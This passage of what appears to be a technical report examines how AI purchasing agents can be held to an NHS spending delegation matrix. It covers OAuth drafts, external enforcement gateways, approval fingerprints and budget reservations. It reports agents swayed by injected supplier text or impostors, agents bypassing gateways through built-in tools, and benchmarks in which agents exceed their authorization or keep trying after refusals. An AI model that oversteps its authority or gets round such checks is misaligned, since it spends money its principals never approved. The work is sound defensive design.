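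The declared fields contain no amount, so an agent could write £6 million where the manager intended £600,000 and this check would not detect the difference. The draft says a server may keep a list of maximum transaction values for each client, but the comparison it describes uses only the actions and locations. The server may also ask the resource owner for consent, but a manager would then have to notice an extra zero in a piece of code, and could in any case approve no more than the matrix allows.

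A policy can also look strict without being strict. Liu and colleagues warn about rules that use "not" to create unintended permissions. An example would be:

```rego
allow if {
    input.action == "create_purchase_order"
    not input.value_ex_vat > 600000
}
```

This blocks orders above £600,000 only if they have a `value_ex_vat` field. Without that field, Rego cannot evaluate the comparison, so the `not` condition succeeds and the order is permitted.

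In the March preview, Liu and colleagues required any policy that an agent submits during a token exchange to permit only a subset of what the original token allowed. The June draft says only that the server "should" verify that the new policy does not appear to exceed the original. It explains that no program can correctly compare every possible pair of Rego policies. That is true of Rego in general, but a delegation matrix mostly uses numbers and short lists, which programs can compare. NHSBT could provide a fixed template and let the agent fill in only the supplier and the maximum. The March preview recommended such templates.

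A simpler protection is to run NHSBT's own rules as well. The purchasing system would accept an order only if both policies permit it, so the proposal would work like the task limit in the previous section and could never add a permission. These four cases show the difference:

| Agent's proposal | Check of the declared fields | Effect if the purchasing system also runs the matrix |
|---|---|---|
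| Orders up to £600,000 from two suppliers | Passes | The subscription still needs its four approvals |
| Orders up to £6 million from any supplier | Passes | Every order still needs the approvals in the matrix |
| The rule with "not", used for an order with no value | Passes | Denied, because the matrix rules require a value |
| Permission to approve orders, which the client's registration does not include | Fails | The server issues no token |

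In the second case, if the required officers approve an order above the £600,000 the manager intended to spend, neither the matrix nor the token will stop it.

Running both policies works only where the purchasing system has access to the matrix. Liu and colleagues designed their proposal mainly for agents that work across several organizations. A supplier's ordering system would not have NHSBT's rules, so the authorization server's check would matter most in these cases. The supplier could also read the policy in a JWT and learn that NHSBT was prepared to spend £600,000.

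The draft also lets the resource refuse an action and list the conditions a new policy must meet. The agent can then request a new policy, ask a person or change its plan. Liu and colleagues recommend changing the plan when an action exceeds the policy only slightly, because this avoids repeated requests. A shopping agent, for example, could choose a cheaper product. But a purchasing agent might shorten the contract to get below a threshold, so NHSBT would have to define which changes an agent may make without asking.

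### Challenging one transaction

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to an approval threshold. Under this proposal, the purchasing system refuses a particular order and the authorization server finds someone who can approve it. This too is an individual draft, dated June 2026 and expiring on 27 December.

The draft treats the client and the agent as separate programs. The agent tries to place the order, while the client is the application through which the manager uses the agent. For the subscription, the procedure would work like this:

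1. The agent sends the £600,000 order with its ordinary token. It includes a header to show that it can handle a challenge.
2. The purchasing system consults the decision point and finds that approvals are missing.
3. The purchasing system refuses the order and returns a challenge, which is a signed description of the transaction.
4. The agent passes the challenge to the client unchanged.
5. The client checks the signature and may show the details to the manager, who can still cancel. It then sends the challenge to the authorization server.
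6. The authorization server checks the challenge, determines who must approve the order and contacts them. The client checks back at intervals.
7. If they approve, the authorization server issues a token for this transaction. The client gives it to the agent.
8. The agent sends the order again with the new token.
9. The purchasing system checks that the token matches both the challenge and the order, then places the order.

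The main contents of the challenge would be:

```json
{
  "iss": "purchasing-system",
  "aud": "nhsbt-login",
  "exp": 1796562300,
  "txn": "order-2026-0417",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "purchase_order",
      "actions": ["create"],
      "supplier": "Example Software Ltd",
      "category": "supplier_contract",
      "value_ex_vat": "600000.00",
      "currency": "GBP",
      "years": 5,
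      "contains_it": true
    }
  ],
  "reason": "This order needs further approval.",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-07" }
}
```

The purchasing system is now the issuer and the authorization server is the recipient, which reverses their roles in an access token. The new token must contain the same `txn` number, so the agent cannot use approval for this order to place a different one.

#### Why the agent may not rewrite the description

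An agent built on a language model that summarizes the request for a director might describe a new five-year contract as "renewal of scheduling software, £120,000", either by mistake or because text in the supplier's quotation misled it. The director would approve the summary, but the purchasing system would place the £600,000 order.

The draft prevents this by limiting the agent to relaying the purchasing system's signed challenge. Any change to the challenge invalidates the signature. The client and the authorization server may not base a decision on the agent's own description, and the client may display only information from the verified challenge or the purchasing system's records. The same rule applies if the challenge passes through several agents.

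The signature proves only that the purchasing system wrote the description. If the agent entered £120,000 in the original order, the purchasing system would sign a challenge for that amount, and every later check would succeed. To prevent this, the purchasing system would have to calculate the whole-life cost from the quotation instead of accepting the agent's figure.

#### Finding the approvers

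Rosomakho and colleagues leave the choice of approver to the authorization server's local policy. The approver can be the requester, another person or "an organizational approval workflow". NHSBT would need a workflow, because the subscription requires approval from three NHSBT officers and the health department's digital team.

Both systems therefore need the matrix, the purchasing system to recognize that approval is missing and the authorization server to identify the approvers. If they use different editions, their results may conflict. To avoid this, both could query the same decision point, or the purchasing system could list the offices whose approval is missing in the signed challenge. The draft permits extra fields, but an authorization server normally ignores any it does not recognize, so NHSBT would have to set up its server to use the list.

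The server may approve less than the challenge requested but never more. If the officers agree to three years instead of five, the token would not cover the original order. The agent would have to submit a new order, with a new value and possibly different approvers.

In the draft's examples, a pending request lasts five minutes and the final token two minutes. Four busy offices might take three days to approve a request, so NHSBT would need to keep requests pending for much longer. It should also lengthen the default five-second interval between the client's checks, which would result in almost 52,000 checks over three days. The final token can still be short-lived, because the agent needs it only after the last approval.

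The draft recommends, but does not always require, that the purchasing system accept such a token only once when an action has a high impact or repeating it would have a further effect. NHSBT should make this compulsory, since sending the same order twice could buy the subscription twice. The purchasing system must then record the tokens it accepts.

The token shows that the authorization server obtained approval, which is enough for the purchasing system to act. It does not have to include the names of the four people who approved the transaction, but an auditor would want them, so NHSBT would have to add them to the token or keep them in the authorization server's records.

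### Old limits, cancelled tokens and shared budgets

All of these formats record a decision made at a particular time. In an example from RFC 9396, the token lasts an hour. With that lifetime, if NHSBT lowered a director's limit at 10:00, a token issued at 9:59 could carry the old limit until 10:59. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but require more frequent token requests. The purchasing system can avoid most of this problem by also checking each order against the current matrix.

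With introspection, the purchasing system can find out that the authorization server has cancelled a token. A system that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting it. Even with introspection, someone has to find every token affected by a change in the matrix. Chen and colleagues note that OAuth's standard procedure revokes one token at a time. It has no common command to cancel everything connected with one task, user or agent.

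Token exchange makes this harder because it doesn't closely link the new token to the old one. If NHSBT cancels the purchasing agent's token when the manager leaves, the contract agent's token may keep working. The authorization server needs its own record of which tokens came from which, or a task identifier that all of them share.

Spending under several valid tokens can also exceed a shared limit. Chen and colleagues describe a traveller who allows 100 units of spending for a trip and uses separate agents for the flight and the hotel. Each agent's authority may be valid, but their combined spending can exceed 100 units. Similarly, if two NHSBT agents share a £600,000 budget and each holds a token for up to £400,000, they could spend £800,000 with one order each. If the tokens are reusable, the total could be higher.

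The authorization server could divide the budget in advance, for example into £350,000 and £250,000. Spending would then stay within the total if each token worked only once, but neither agent could use money the other left unspent. More flexible sharing requires a record of spending that every order updates, and Chen and colleagues find no standard way to maintain one across separately run systems.

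## Enforcing the check, collecting approvals and keeping running totals

The easiest way to apply the rules is to paste the matrix into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within its limits. The alternative is an enforcement point outside the agent that every tool call must pass.

### An agent that checks itself

An agent with the matrix in its instructions may notice problems that no rule covers, such as a quotation addressed to a different hospital. But its behavior depends on the model and on whatever else it has just read. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 language models on eight scenarios, five times each, in which someone tried to get an agent to misuse its tools. A model passed a scenario only if it never made the dangerous call. The 14 models that completed the full set passed between 38% and 100% of the scenarios, and the most expensive model passed only half.

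Moving the check outside the model makes the outcome more predictable. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites an enforcement system, PCAS, that raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93%.

### A check the agent cannot skip

Uchibeke's design, published in March 2026, gives each agent a signed "passport" that lists the actions it may take and the limits on them, such as $5,000 per payment. Before every tool call, the agent framework (the program that runs the model and its tools) pauses and sends the call to a decision service. The service checks the call against the passport and the rules for that kind of action, then returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate". It denies the call if either the passport or the rules are missing, and it signs a record of every decision.

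Uchibeke's company tested the design in a public contest, with a $5,000 prize for talking a banking agent into an unauthorized transfer. At the easiest level, where the policy permitted almost everything, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, all 879 failed, but the agent had no permitted actions and a limit of $0, so it could not have made a legitimate payment either. The contest is good evidence that persuading the model does not get a payment past the check. It is much weaker evidence that a policy can separate proper payments from improper ones, which a purchasing agent's policy would need to do.

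The service took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, not counting the network trip from the agent. A tool call usually takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds, so users would hardly notice the delay.

Two of the limits that Uchibeke acknowledges matter a lot for a delegation matrix. The service judges each call separately, so a series of small payments can together exceed a total limit. The sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but the published procedure keeps no record of earlier payments to check against it. The "escalate" answer exists only in the specification, and even there a payment above the limit gets "deny", whereas a matrix would normally send it to a more senior approver.

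Kodathala's system, published in July 2026, runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot change. Users sign each message with a secret key, and every tool call must refer to the latest signed message, which links the call to the user whose authority applies. The gateway then checks the user's role, the details of the call and the number of recent calls.

With this gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls in the eight scenarios got through. Kodathala points out that this was inevitable, because the policy reserved those tools for the agent's owner and the person asking was someone else. A comparison on nine other cases is more informative. Rules about the details of a call blocked four, but in the other five an impostor asked for something the real owner was allowed to do. Adding the signed identity blocked all nine. A purchasing agent faces the same risk of impersonation when someone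 messages it claiming to be the finance director.

The gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. This is far below Uchibeke's figure, which is for a cloud service that also signs its answers, whereas the gateway calculates locally. Neither delay matters much compared with the model's response time, which ranged from 1.1 to 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests.

Strict rules can also block legitimate work. In a banking test, the gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It stopped seven calls that attackers had prompted, but it also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. This reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. The attacks had failed even without the gateway, so in this test it blocked legitimate work with no measured benefit. A purchasing system could avoid much of this problem by asking for approval of a new supplier instead of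 refusing the order.

The two approaches catch different mistakes:

| Situation | Agent checks itself | Enforcement point outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's document persuades the agent that a £90,000 order has approval | The order may go through | Stops the order, because the approval is not on file |
| An impostor asks for an order | Depends on the model | Stops it if the system verifies who sent the message |
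| The order is within the limit, but nobody needs the goods | The agent may notice | Permits it |
| The amount covers one year of a five-year contract | The agent may notice when it reads the quotation | Permits it, unless the system calculates the value itself |

It makes sense to use both the model's own refusals and an outside check, with the outside check deciding. At the easiest level of Uchibeke's contest, the model itself declined 202 of the 788 attempts before they reached the policy.

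### Where the enforcement point should stand

Surapani and colleagues describe six possible places for an enforcement point and a trade-off between them. Close to the model, it has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. Close to the system that carries out the action, it is harder to bypass but has less information about why the agent is acting. Three of the places matter most for purchasing:

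| Place | Information available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request, the task limit and earlier steps | The agent may have another route to the purchasing system |
| Tool gateway | The tool, the details of the call and the token | It may lack the original task and the documents behind the request |
| Finance system | Budgets, past orders and orders from every other route | It may identify only the account that placed the order |

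In Kodathala's trials with two agent frameworks whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. The strongest remedy in the paper is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, which uses them only after authorizing a call, so an agent that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to use.

For a delegation matrix, the final check belongs in the finance system, because people place orders there too and a spending total that covers only the agent's orders would be wrong. The framework should still attach the user's identity, the task and the source documents to each request, since the finance system can't determine these on its own.

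### Tying an approval to one transaction

When the check finds that approvals are missing, the software has to collect them and prevent anyone from using them for a different order. European payment rules offer a model. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code authorizing a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the recipient, and that changing either invalidates the code.

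They argue that an agent's approvals should cover every detail of the action. For the £600,000 software subscription, the amount and the supplier would leave out the length of the contract and whether it contains IT spending, both of which affect who must approve it. A record of one approval might look like this:

```
approval      A-2231
order         order-2026-0417
fingerprint   9f3c...e1
office        Assistant Director Commercial
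rules         Scheme of Delegation, April 2025
expires       11 December 2026, 17:00
uses left     1
```

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the complete order. If the agent changes the supplier, the price or the term, the fingerprint changes and the approval no longer matches. The approver should see a description generated from the order by the purchasing system, for the same reason that the transaction challenge in the previous section bars the agent from rewriting the description.

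Some agent tools let the approver edit a request before accepting it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This is convenient when there is only one approver. It becomes awkward with four, because any edit changes the request's fingerprint and everyone who has already approved it has to review the new version.

The expiry must allow for the slowest office, or the first approval will lapse before the last one arrives. But a longer expiry also leaves more time for the facts to change, so the purchasing system should check everything again just before it places the order:

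1. Recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one in each approval.
2. Confirm that no approval has expired and that nobody has used or withdrawn it.
3. Confirm that each approver still holds the office.
4. Run the rules again with the current budget and the current edition of the matrix.
5. Mark the approvals as used and place the order.

The fourth step may produce a different list of approvers if a new edition took effect in the meantime. The organization has to decide whether approvals given under the old edition still count. Until it does, the software should hold the order and ask for any approval that the new edition adds.

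### Reviewers who approve too readily

An approval protects the organization only if the approver is willing and able to refuse. Recent experiments suggest that people miss a lot when an agent keeps asking for approval.

The largest of these comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research firm had 1,053 paid testers use the company's programming agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no real project to lose.

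People also let through many excessive actions in everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action let about 40% of the seven through. Another group could set rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. Having fewer prompts did not by itself make people more careful, and about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. This group chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for.

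Better information seems to help approvers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and recorded 960 decisions, including some about procurement. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the approver saw | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
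|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and reviewers using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the improper requests.

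Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's users approve 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadlines instead of trust.

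None of these studies involved a finance director approving purchases from their own budget. Such a person has more at stake and knows what things normally cost, so the percentages may not carry over, but the drop in attention over a long session probably will.

### How high to set a threshold

A low approval threshold sends more orders to a person, but each may get less attention. Suppose an approver handles a week's orders in one sitting, and 200 of them are above £5,000. Of these, 180 average £10,000, while the other 20 exceed £25,000 and average £75,000. One order in a hundred is improper, whatever its size.

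Each review takes 33.2 seconds, as with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The approver catches 17% of improper orders in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, in line with Anthropic's figures. Over 200 reviews in random order, the approver catches an average of 8% of improper orders.

| | Threshold of £5,000 | Threshold of £25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to review each week | 200 | 20 |
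| Review time | 1 hour 51 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Expected value of improper orders reviewed | £33,000 | £15,000 |
| Share caught | 8% | 17% |
| Expected value stopped | £2,640 | £2,550 |

The lower threshold takes ten times as long and stops only £90 more. If the approver could stay at 17% for all 200 reviews, the lower threshold would stop £5,610, so spreading the work over several days might help more than changing the threshold. Reviewing the 20 largest orders first would also raise the amount stopped at the lower threshold, from £2,640 to £3,810.

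These numbers combine two unrelated experiments with an invented set of orders, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show where NHSBT should set a limit. An organization could use its own order values instead and test its approvers by planting a few improper requests.

It can also reduce the number of prompts without raising a threshold. Zhou and Zhang point out that several tool calls may carry out one decision that a person has already approved. An officer who has approved the purchase of laboratory benches should not have to approve the supplier record, the order and the delivery booking separately, provided each matches the approved purchase.

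### Three orders that each pass

Suppose a manager may approve purchases of up to £50,000, and an agent places three orders for £20,000 each. A rule that checks each order separately permits all three, although together they cost £60,000. The agent may have chosen three small deliveries because they were cheaper or faster, with no intention of avoiding the limit.

Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the research they reviewed that fully limits what an agent accumulates over a whole task. They were mainly concerned with information, such as an agent that combines several harmless records into a sensitive one. For money, the arithmetic is easy:

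```
total(r) = value of order r
         + value of every earlier order q
           for which same_purchase(q, r) is true
```

The difficulty is in defining `same_purchase`. A rule could group orders by supplier and date, or by project, and the choice changes the result:

| Three orders of £20,000 | Total if grouped by supplier over 90 days | Total if grouped by project |
|---|---|---|
| Benches from one supplier for one laboratory | £60,000 | £60,000 |
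| Benches, flooring and lighting from three suppliers for one laboratory | £20,000 each | £60,000 |
| Cleaning materials from one supplier for three unrelated sites | £60,000 | £20,000 each |

Grouping by supplier misses the laboratory refurbishment in the second row. It also combines the cleaning orders in the third row, which three site managers may have placed without knowing about one another's orders. Applying both rules and taking the higher total would catch more split purchases but also send more ordinary orders for approval.

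This decision belongs to whoever owns the limit, because it determines what the matrix means. NHSBT has already made a similar decision for agency workers, counting those rehired within three months as continuous. A rule for purchases needs the same kind of period and a list of the facts that link two orders.

Those facts should come from the finance system where possible, because an agent that chooses its own project code could separate related orders by mistake. If the code is missing, the software should not treat the order as unrelated to others. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built returns "unknown" for an action when its evidence is incomplete, and in their strictest configuration it blocks those actions as well as clear violations.

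The running total should also include orders awaiting approval, and the software should record refusals. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that carried on with a different approach after several refusals. In purchasing, an agent whose £60,000 order was refused might submit three smaller ones.

Even with a good definition, the check catches a split purchase only after some of the orders have gone through. The first two orders bring the total to £40,000 and are allowed. The third takes the total over the limit and goes to a more senior approver, who can no longer prevent the first two. The approval screen should show all three orders, so that the approver knows the decision concerns a £60,000 purchase.

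### Two agents and one balance

A running total can also fail when two agents use it at the same time. Suppose a budget has £30,000 left. Two agents check the balance before either places an order, and then each places one for £20,000. Either order alone would fit within the budget, but together they overspend it by £10,000.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Checking more often doesn't help, because two agents can still both check before either places an order. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget, so overruns are worth guarding against even in a small system.

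The solution is to reserve the money before acting. The finance system must check the balance and make the reservation as one indivisible step, so that no other request can come between them:

```
begin
    available = budget - spent - reserved
    if amount > available, refuse
    reserved = reserved + amount
end
```

| Step | Balance check only | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A finds £30,000 | Agent A reserves £20,000, which leaves £10,000 |
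| 2 | Agent B finds £30,000 | Agent B asks for £20,000, and the system refuses |
| 3 | Agent A orders for £20,000 | Agent A orders for £20,000 |
| 4 | Agent B orders for £20,000 | Agent B asks the budget holder what to do |
| Result | £10,000 overspent | £10,000 left |

*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, separates the two operations in the same way. A preliminary check can reject a request that is too large, but only a reservation sets anything aside.

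The alternative is to divide the budget in advance, as with the tokens in the previous section. When one agent hands work to another, *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an allowance of minus $5,000 would have increased the first agent's budget by $5,000. The developers fixed this in the next version, but negative amounts are worth testing in any spending system.

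Budget reservations do not stop the three £20,000 orders from exceeding the manager's £50,000 limit, because that limit applies to a purchase, not a budget. The software can identify a budget by its code in the accounts, but a purchase has no such code until someone defines which orders belong to it. The software can then reserve part of the purchase limit for each order in the same way.

If the system reserves the money only after the last approval, the money may be gone by the time four officers have reviewed the request. If it reserves the money on submission, an agent that submits many speculative requests could tie up the whole budget. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve on submission with an expiry date and limit the number of open requests per agent.

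### Retries and unknown outcomes

Suppose the agent sends a £20,000 order and the connection fails before the supplier's system replies. The supplier may already have accepted the order, so if the agent tries again, it could buy the goods twice.

The usual protection against duplicate orders is to send the same identifier with every attempt at an order. If the supplier's system supports this, it recognizes the repeated identifier and does not create a second order. Repeated attempts at the same order should also count as one use of a single-use approval. Otherwise, the officers would have to approve the order again after every network fault.

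Zhou and Zhang explain why this standard method is less reliable with agents. An ordinary program repeats the same request, but an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the quantity, splitting the order or trying another tool, and the new request may have a new identifier. The purchasing system should therefore assign the identifier to the need, such as "benches for laboratory 4", before the agent contacts any supplier. Every later order for those benches would have to use that identifier, which again depends on deciding which orders are the same purchase.

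The reservation must also stay in place while the outcome is uncertain. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a design that keeps the money reserved until there is proof that the action had no effect. If nobody can ever establish what happened, the system may write the amount off but may not silently make it available again. With £30,000 in the budget and a £20,000 order in doubt, other agents can use only £10,000.

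This is safe but can block useful work for a long time, as Zhou and Zhang acknowledge. Unlike a fully automated system, a purchasing department can have someone phone the supplier, so the software should pass the order to a named person after a fixed time, say one working day.

### Delayed actions and withdrawn approvals

Agents can also prepare actions that take effect much later. If an agent schedules a subscription renewal for 1 April, the budget, the office-holders or the matrix may have changed by then. The purchasing system should repeat the full check on 1 April instead of relying on the one it made when the agent scheduled the renewal.

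An officer may also withdraw an approval while the order is in progress. The effect depends on how far the order has gone:

| Stage | Effect of withdrawing the approval |
|---|---|
| Waiting in the organization's own system | The final check fails, and the system cancels the order and releases the money |
| Sent, with no reply | The system blocks any retry, but the first attempt may have succeeded, so the money stays reserved |
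| Accepted by the supplier | The organization has to ask the supplier to cancel |
| Delivered or paid | Only a return or refund can help |

Revoking the agent's token does not cancel an order that the supplier has already received. A refund also does not undo the disclosure of information, such as a confidential specification that the agent sent with the order.

Zhou and Zhang note that outside services differ in whether they can cancel requests, detect duplicates or report outcomes. An organization should check which of these a supplier's system supports before connecting an agent to it. If the system supports none, a person should place the larger orders, because the organization would have no automatic way to stop or trace an order after the agent sent it.

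## Ambiguous instructions, uncertain facts and clauses that need judgment

All of these checks start from an order the agent has already written. They are reliable only if the order matches what the manager wanted, its facts are right and software can apply every relevant clause. Otherwise, the software can apply its encoded rules correctly and still allow the wrong purchase.

### One instruction, four readings

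Suppose an NHSBT manager tells an agent, "Sort out the software renewal before Friday." The current contract costs £120,000 a year before VAT, and the money is in the budget. The manager might want to renew for one year or for three, negotiate a lower price, or cancel. If a renewal counts as an ordinary supplier contract, the April 2025 scheme gives these results:

| Reading | Value excluding VAT | Result |
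|---|---|---|
| Renew for one year | £120,000 | Needs an executive director, the Head of Commercial, the CDIO and the health department's digital team |
| Renew for three years | £360,000 | Needs the same approvals, but from the Assistant Director Commercial instead of the Head of Commercial |
| Negotiate | Not yet known | No row covers the talks, and the new contract needs the approvals for its final value |
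| Cancel | None | No row covers cancellation, so the default answer is "deny" |

The rules judge every reading but cannot choose between them. NHSBT could properly place either renewal order, and the two differ by £240,000.

The default answer also pushes the agent towards spending. If it tries to cancel and is refused, the renewals are the only interpretations it can still carry out by Friday. If the contract expires on Friday anyway, doing nothing has the same effect as cancelling, but the check never runs because the agent makes no tool call.

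The approvers see the order before it goes out, so they may notice if the agent has misread the instructions. But the Head of Commercial, who can judge whether the price is fair, may not know that the manager plans to replace the software next spring. If the agent is allowed to buy something without further approval, nobody sees the order.

### What agents do with vague instructions

Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within the permissions they had set. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, expands 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the instruction did not authorize.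 In one example, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

The test measured how often agents take unauthorized actions when the system does not block them. Four models, each run at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, produced 6,864 runs. The agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of them, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. The rate was about the same (19.1%) in runs where the agent completed the task. Reasoning effort also made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

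On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A purchasing department that defends its agent only against attackers would therefore miss much of the problem. The overall rate does not predict how often an agent would overstep in purchasing, because the tasks are short and deliberately include pressures. It also counts only the unauthorized actions that the designers had listed in advance.

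Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how vague instructions were in UnderSpecBench, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code. The versions combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target and two levels of possible damage, for a total of 2,208 prompts. These three features correspond to the action, object and environment in attribute-based access control, so details missing from an instruction are also missing from the inputs to an authorization rule.

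The five combinations of agent and model crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Performance fell most when the target was unclear. Agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted when the instruction named the target exactly, but in only 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Vagueness about the action lowered the figure from 50.9% to 29.4%.

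The possible damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to shared or live systems. If purchasing agents behave the same way, they are unlikely to ask more often about a £360,000 order than about a £3,600 one.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, probably because "which one do you mean?" is an easy question to ask, but their questions did not increase steadily as the action became vaguer. An agent handling the software renewal may therefore not ask when only one contract is due, because the target is clear and only the action is in doubt. The models in the experiment, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are weaker than the best ones now available, and newer models may ask more readily.

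### Judging an action and taking it

An organization could test its agent by showing it proposed orders and asking whether it would check with someone first. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gives reasons to distrust the answers. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model has four possible responses:

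- act now
- ask for permission
- request a missing fact
- refuse

Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair are designed to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see the result. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 p.m. One user asked for that change, while the other only asked the agent to review the calendar for conflicts.

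Ten models from five families each judged every scenario five times, which gave 7,800 answers. The models matched the majority label of three computer-science students in 50.6% to 73.4% of cases. On the 27 purchasing scenarios, the range was wider, from 20.0% to 90.4%.

High agreement with the students was weak evidence that a model had noticed what mattered. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only nine of the 48 pairs, while the models responded as intended in 45.8% to 70.8% of them. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

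In a follow-up, the models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools. They could ask the user a question at any time, but every one of them asked less often than when it had judged the same scenarios. Five of the ten are shown here:

| Model | Asked for permission when judging | Ended with a question when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
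| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The experiment does not show what caused the drop, because several things changed at once: the models no longer saw a proposed action, had to write their own tool call, and received no mention of permission. A buyer should still test an agent by giving it work rather than asking for its opinion of finished orders.

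Models did far better when the rules were explicit. Pochampally tested three of the ten models on 96 cases in which a written policy settled the answer. One policy allows the agent to reschedule a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. Other policies require one condition, both of two conditions, or either of two. The models scored 97.3% to 100% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. They never attempted an unauthorized action, and the errors that Pochampally describes were unnecessary questions. All three models also made the right choice in all 17 decisions adapted from a retail benchmark.

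These results support writing the matrix as explicit rules, but the test supplied every fact the rules needed, such as "all attendees are employees", so a model only had to apply the policy. A purchasing agent often has to establish the facts first, and its instructions may not make clear what it should do.

The comparison with the students is the weakest part of the study. All three students agreed on 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed on 70, and the other seven had no majority. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.543 on whether to act and 0.437 on which of the four responses to choose. The scenarios are also synthetic, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else. The drop in asking compares each model with itself, so it does not depend on the students.

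### An agent that picks its own approver

The manager's renewal might include a new module, a small team to install it and some retraining. Under the broad definition used by NHS Blood and Transplant, that could make it a project instead of an ordinary supplier contract. If the agent fills in the category field, it also chooses who approves the purchase:

| Value excluding VAT | As a supplier contract | As a project |
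|---|---|---|
| £120,000 | Executive director and Head of Commercial | Director (Band 9) and commercial team |
| £360,000 | Executive director and Assistant Director Commercial | Executive director and commercial team |
| £600,000 | Executive director and Assistant Director Commercial | Investment Committee and commercial team |

The CDIO and the department's digital team take part in all six cases. At £120,000, calling the purchase a project replaces an executive director with a less senior director. At £600,000, calling it a contract avoids the Investment Committee. A programmer therefore can't safely make either label the default.

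The agent may write "renewal" simply because the manager used that word, without trying to avoid an approver. Every later check then works as designed, but the file contains a complete set of approvals from the wrong people. Mistakes about contract length, VAT or IT content can have the same effect.

One solution is to apply the rules under every category that might fit. If C(r) is the set of possible categories for a request *r*, then:

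```
Permit(r)  if and only if  Permit(r, c) for every category c in C(r)
```

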